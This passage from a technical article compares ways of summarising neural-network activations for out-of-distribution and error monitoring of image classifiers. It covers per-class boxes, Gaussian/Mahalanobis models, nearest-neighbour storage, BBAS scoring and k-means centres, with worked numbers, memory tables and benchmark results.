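The five vectors above have a mean of (3, 3), with a variance of 3.6 along the rising diagonal and 0.4 across it. The input (5, 1) deviates from the mean by (2, −2), which has a squared length of 8 and lies entirely across the diagonal, so its score is 8/0.4 = 20. With the threshold at 2.5, the highest score of any training vector, the Gaussian monitor rejects (5, 1), which the single box accepted. The vector (5, 5) is just as far from the mean but lies along the diagonal, so it scores only 8/3.6 = 2.2 and passes. The Gaussian monitor also accepts (5.1, 4.6), which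 scores 2.2, while the box rejects it for being slightly outside.

A Gaussian describes correlated values well, but it treats values in the gaps between groups as normal. The ten-value class from the SENA example (10, 13, 15, 16, 18, 22, 40, 41, 43 and 70) has a mean of 28.8 and a variance of 329.4. An input at 41 scores 0.45, while an input at 30, which is in a gap, scores 0.004 and so looks almost completely normal. Three boxes covering 10 to 22, 40 to 43, and 70 accept 41 and reject 30.

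With only two boxes, the isolated sample at 70 joins the group around 40 and raises the upper limit of its box from 43 to 70. One outlier stretches a box this far however many other samples there are, but its effect on a mean or covariance shrinks as the class grows. A nearest-neighbour monitor that stores the outlier accepts inputs near it, but not everything between it and the group. The builder of a box monitor therefore still needs to filter the samples before summarising them. Deleting a bad sample later is also harder, because a box doesn't record which sample determined each limit.

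### How much does each summary store?

With 512 neurons, a box takes as much memory as two stored vectors. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has 512 × 513/2 = 131,328 distinct values, about as many as 257 stored vectors. The table gives calculated totals for CIFAR-10's ten classes at 4 bytes per number:

| What the monitor stores | Memory | Equivalent number of stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
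| One mean per class | 20 kB | 10 |
| Three boxes per class | 123 kB | 60 |
| Ten means and a shared covariance | 0.55 MB | 267 |
| On/off patterns of all 50,000 images, uncompressed | 3.2 MB | 1,563 |
| A mean and a covariance for each class | 5.3 MB | 2,575 |
| SENA's 500 vectors per class | 10.2 MB | 5,000 |

Gaussian monitors save less running time than memory in this setting. Multiplying a vector by a 512 × 512 matrix takes about 262,000 multiplications, about as many as comparing it with SENA's 500 vectors for one class. Both savings grow with the dataset. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, 1,000 means and a shared covariance take about 17 MB instead of 10.5 GB, and each check takes about 6 million multiplications instead of 2.6 billion.

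### Gaussians against nearest neighbours

Müller and Hein compared Gaussian and nearest-neighbour detectors on 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. With the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 48.9% of the OOD images on average and the Gaussian detector accepted 42.5%. The Gaussian detector did better on 35 of the 44 networks. But on one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, it accepted 95.5% of the OOD images, compared with 47.0% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

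They trace such failures to the lengths of the activation vectors, which in some networks vary far more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance allows. Short vectors then get low scores whether or not the image is normal. Plain black images can pass because they barely activate the network.

Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance reduced the average share of accepted OOD images to 34.9%. The scaled version beat nearest neighbours on all 44 networks. It also spread the false alarms over more classes. On one network, the rejected normal images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. Rejecting 5% of the 50,000 validation images at random would affect about 920 classes, so the false alarms were still concentrated in some classes.

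Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that how well Gaussian detectors work depends heavily on how the network was trained, and that the network's classification accuracy doesn't reliably predict it. They divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, which they choose from normal data alone. With this scaling, the Gaussian detector accepted fewer OOD images than nearest neighbours did on at least eight of twelve networks, by 1.5 to 11.9 points. *MahaVar* (2026) combines the distance to the nearest class mean with how much the distances to the class means differ, because the nearest distance alone leaves out useful information.

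*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for a ResNet-50 on the same five OOD collections. Averaged over the five, nearest neighbours accepted 48.8% of the OOD images and the unscaled Gaussian accepted 71.9%. For Müller and Hein's standard ResNet-50, nearest neighbours accepted 67.8% and the Gaussian 49.5%. The architecture is the same, so the difference probably comes from the trained weights, and a builder can't choose between the two methods from the architecture alone.

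### Boxes with a graded score

Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), the method of Yahiaoui and colleagues, replaces the box monitor's yes-or-no test with a score. It works as follows:

1. For each channel in selected convolutional layers, it records the lowest and highest activation and the fraction of image positions where the channel is active. It adds the penultimate values and scales everything except the fractions to a common length.
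2. It clusters the training images of each class by their activation fractions and builds a box around each cluster.
3. For a new image, it counts the values outside each box of a class and takes the lowest count. Another version adds up how far the values lie outside.
4. It averages these scores over the classes, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities.

With counting, an image isn't rejected just because one value among hundreds is slightly out of range. The table shows AUROCs for OOD images that clearly differ from the training classes (far) and for those that resemble them (near). The relative Gaussian method subtracts the score under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Neither Gaussian method scales the vectors to length 1.

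| Training data and network | Gaussian, far / near | Relative Gaussian, far / near | Nearest neighbours, far / near | BBAS, far / near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.7 / 84.2 | 92.2 / 89.8 | 93.0 / 90.6 | 94.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.4 / 58.7 | 82.9 / 80.2 | 82.4 / 80.2 | 88.7 / 80.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.3 / 55.4 | 86.4 / 77.0 | 90.2 / 71.1 | 95.1 / 78.6 |
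| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 92.6 / 79.0 | 92.6 / 80.1 | 90.8 / 74.1 | 92.0 / 82.3 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 91.5 / 75.2 | 92.3 / 78.3 | 89.4 / 71.6 | 93.0 / 83.0 |

BBAS does best in eight of the ten comparisons, but much of its lead on the ResNets comes from using more information than the other detectors. With only the penultimate layer and no weighting by class probabilities, it scored 92.5 / 90.0 on CIFAR-10 and 83.5 / 79.6 on CIFAR-100, about level with nearest neighbours. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, the weighting alone raised the scores from 91.8 / 75.5 to 95.1 / 78.6. The boxes therefore compare well with stored samples, but these results don't show that the boxes describe the training region better.

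BBAS doesn't have a fixed size either. Yahiaoui and colleagues criticise nearest-neighbour methods because their stored data don't reduce to a summary independent of the dataset, but they set the number of boxes for each class to the square root of its number of training images. A CIFAR-10 class gets 70 boxes, which for the penultimate layer alone take as much memory as 140 stored vectors, or 2.8% of the class. The figure is about 5.5% for ImageNet, whereas Sun and colleagues matched their full set with a random 1%.

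All these comparisons measure OOD detection. For the methods discussed here, the main evidence on detecting a network's own errors is SENA's comparison with outside-the-box, in which boxes won 22 of 38 tests and used far less memory.

### When is a summary enough?

A single Gaussian per class is a good first choice if the class forms one compact group in the monitored layer, especially if the vectors are scaled to length 1. Boxes suit hardware that has little memory or must respond within a fixed time. A monitor that scores by average distance, as SENA does, gains little from storing samples, because one mean and one number reproduce most of its decisions.

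A summary cannot replace the stored samples if it rejects a valid group that a monitor with the full set accepts, or if it accepts errors that fall in a gap between groups. The builder can check for both with the same held-out test used to choose the size of a reference set. If the summary does worse only on classes with several groups, the builder can use more boxes or Gaussians, or stored samples, for those classes and keep the smaller summary for the others.

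With k-means, the monitor can store anything from one centre per class, which is the class mean, to one centre per training vector, which is the full set. Each centre takes half the memory of a box, and averaging removes the peculiarities of individual samples.

But a centre can fall where there are no data. If k-means divides the ten-value class in two, the second centre is at 48.5, in the gap between 43 and 70. Storing the nearest real sample instead, as PaAno does, avoids this. A monitor that stores only centres, without a radius for each, also treats every cluster as round and equally wide. *Outside the Box* found balls too coarse because neurons have different ranges. Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation would reduce this problem.

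A builder can start with one centre per class and add more until misses at a fixed false-alarm rate stop falling. If that takes hundreds of centres per class, the builder should also test a random sample of the same size, which is simpler to build.
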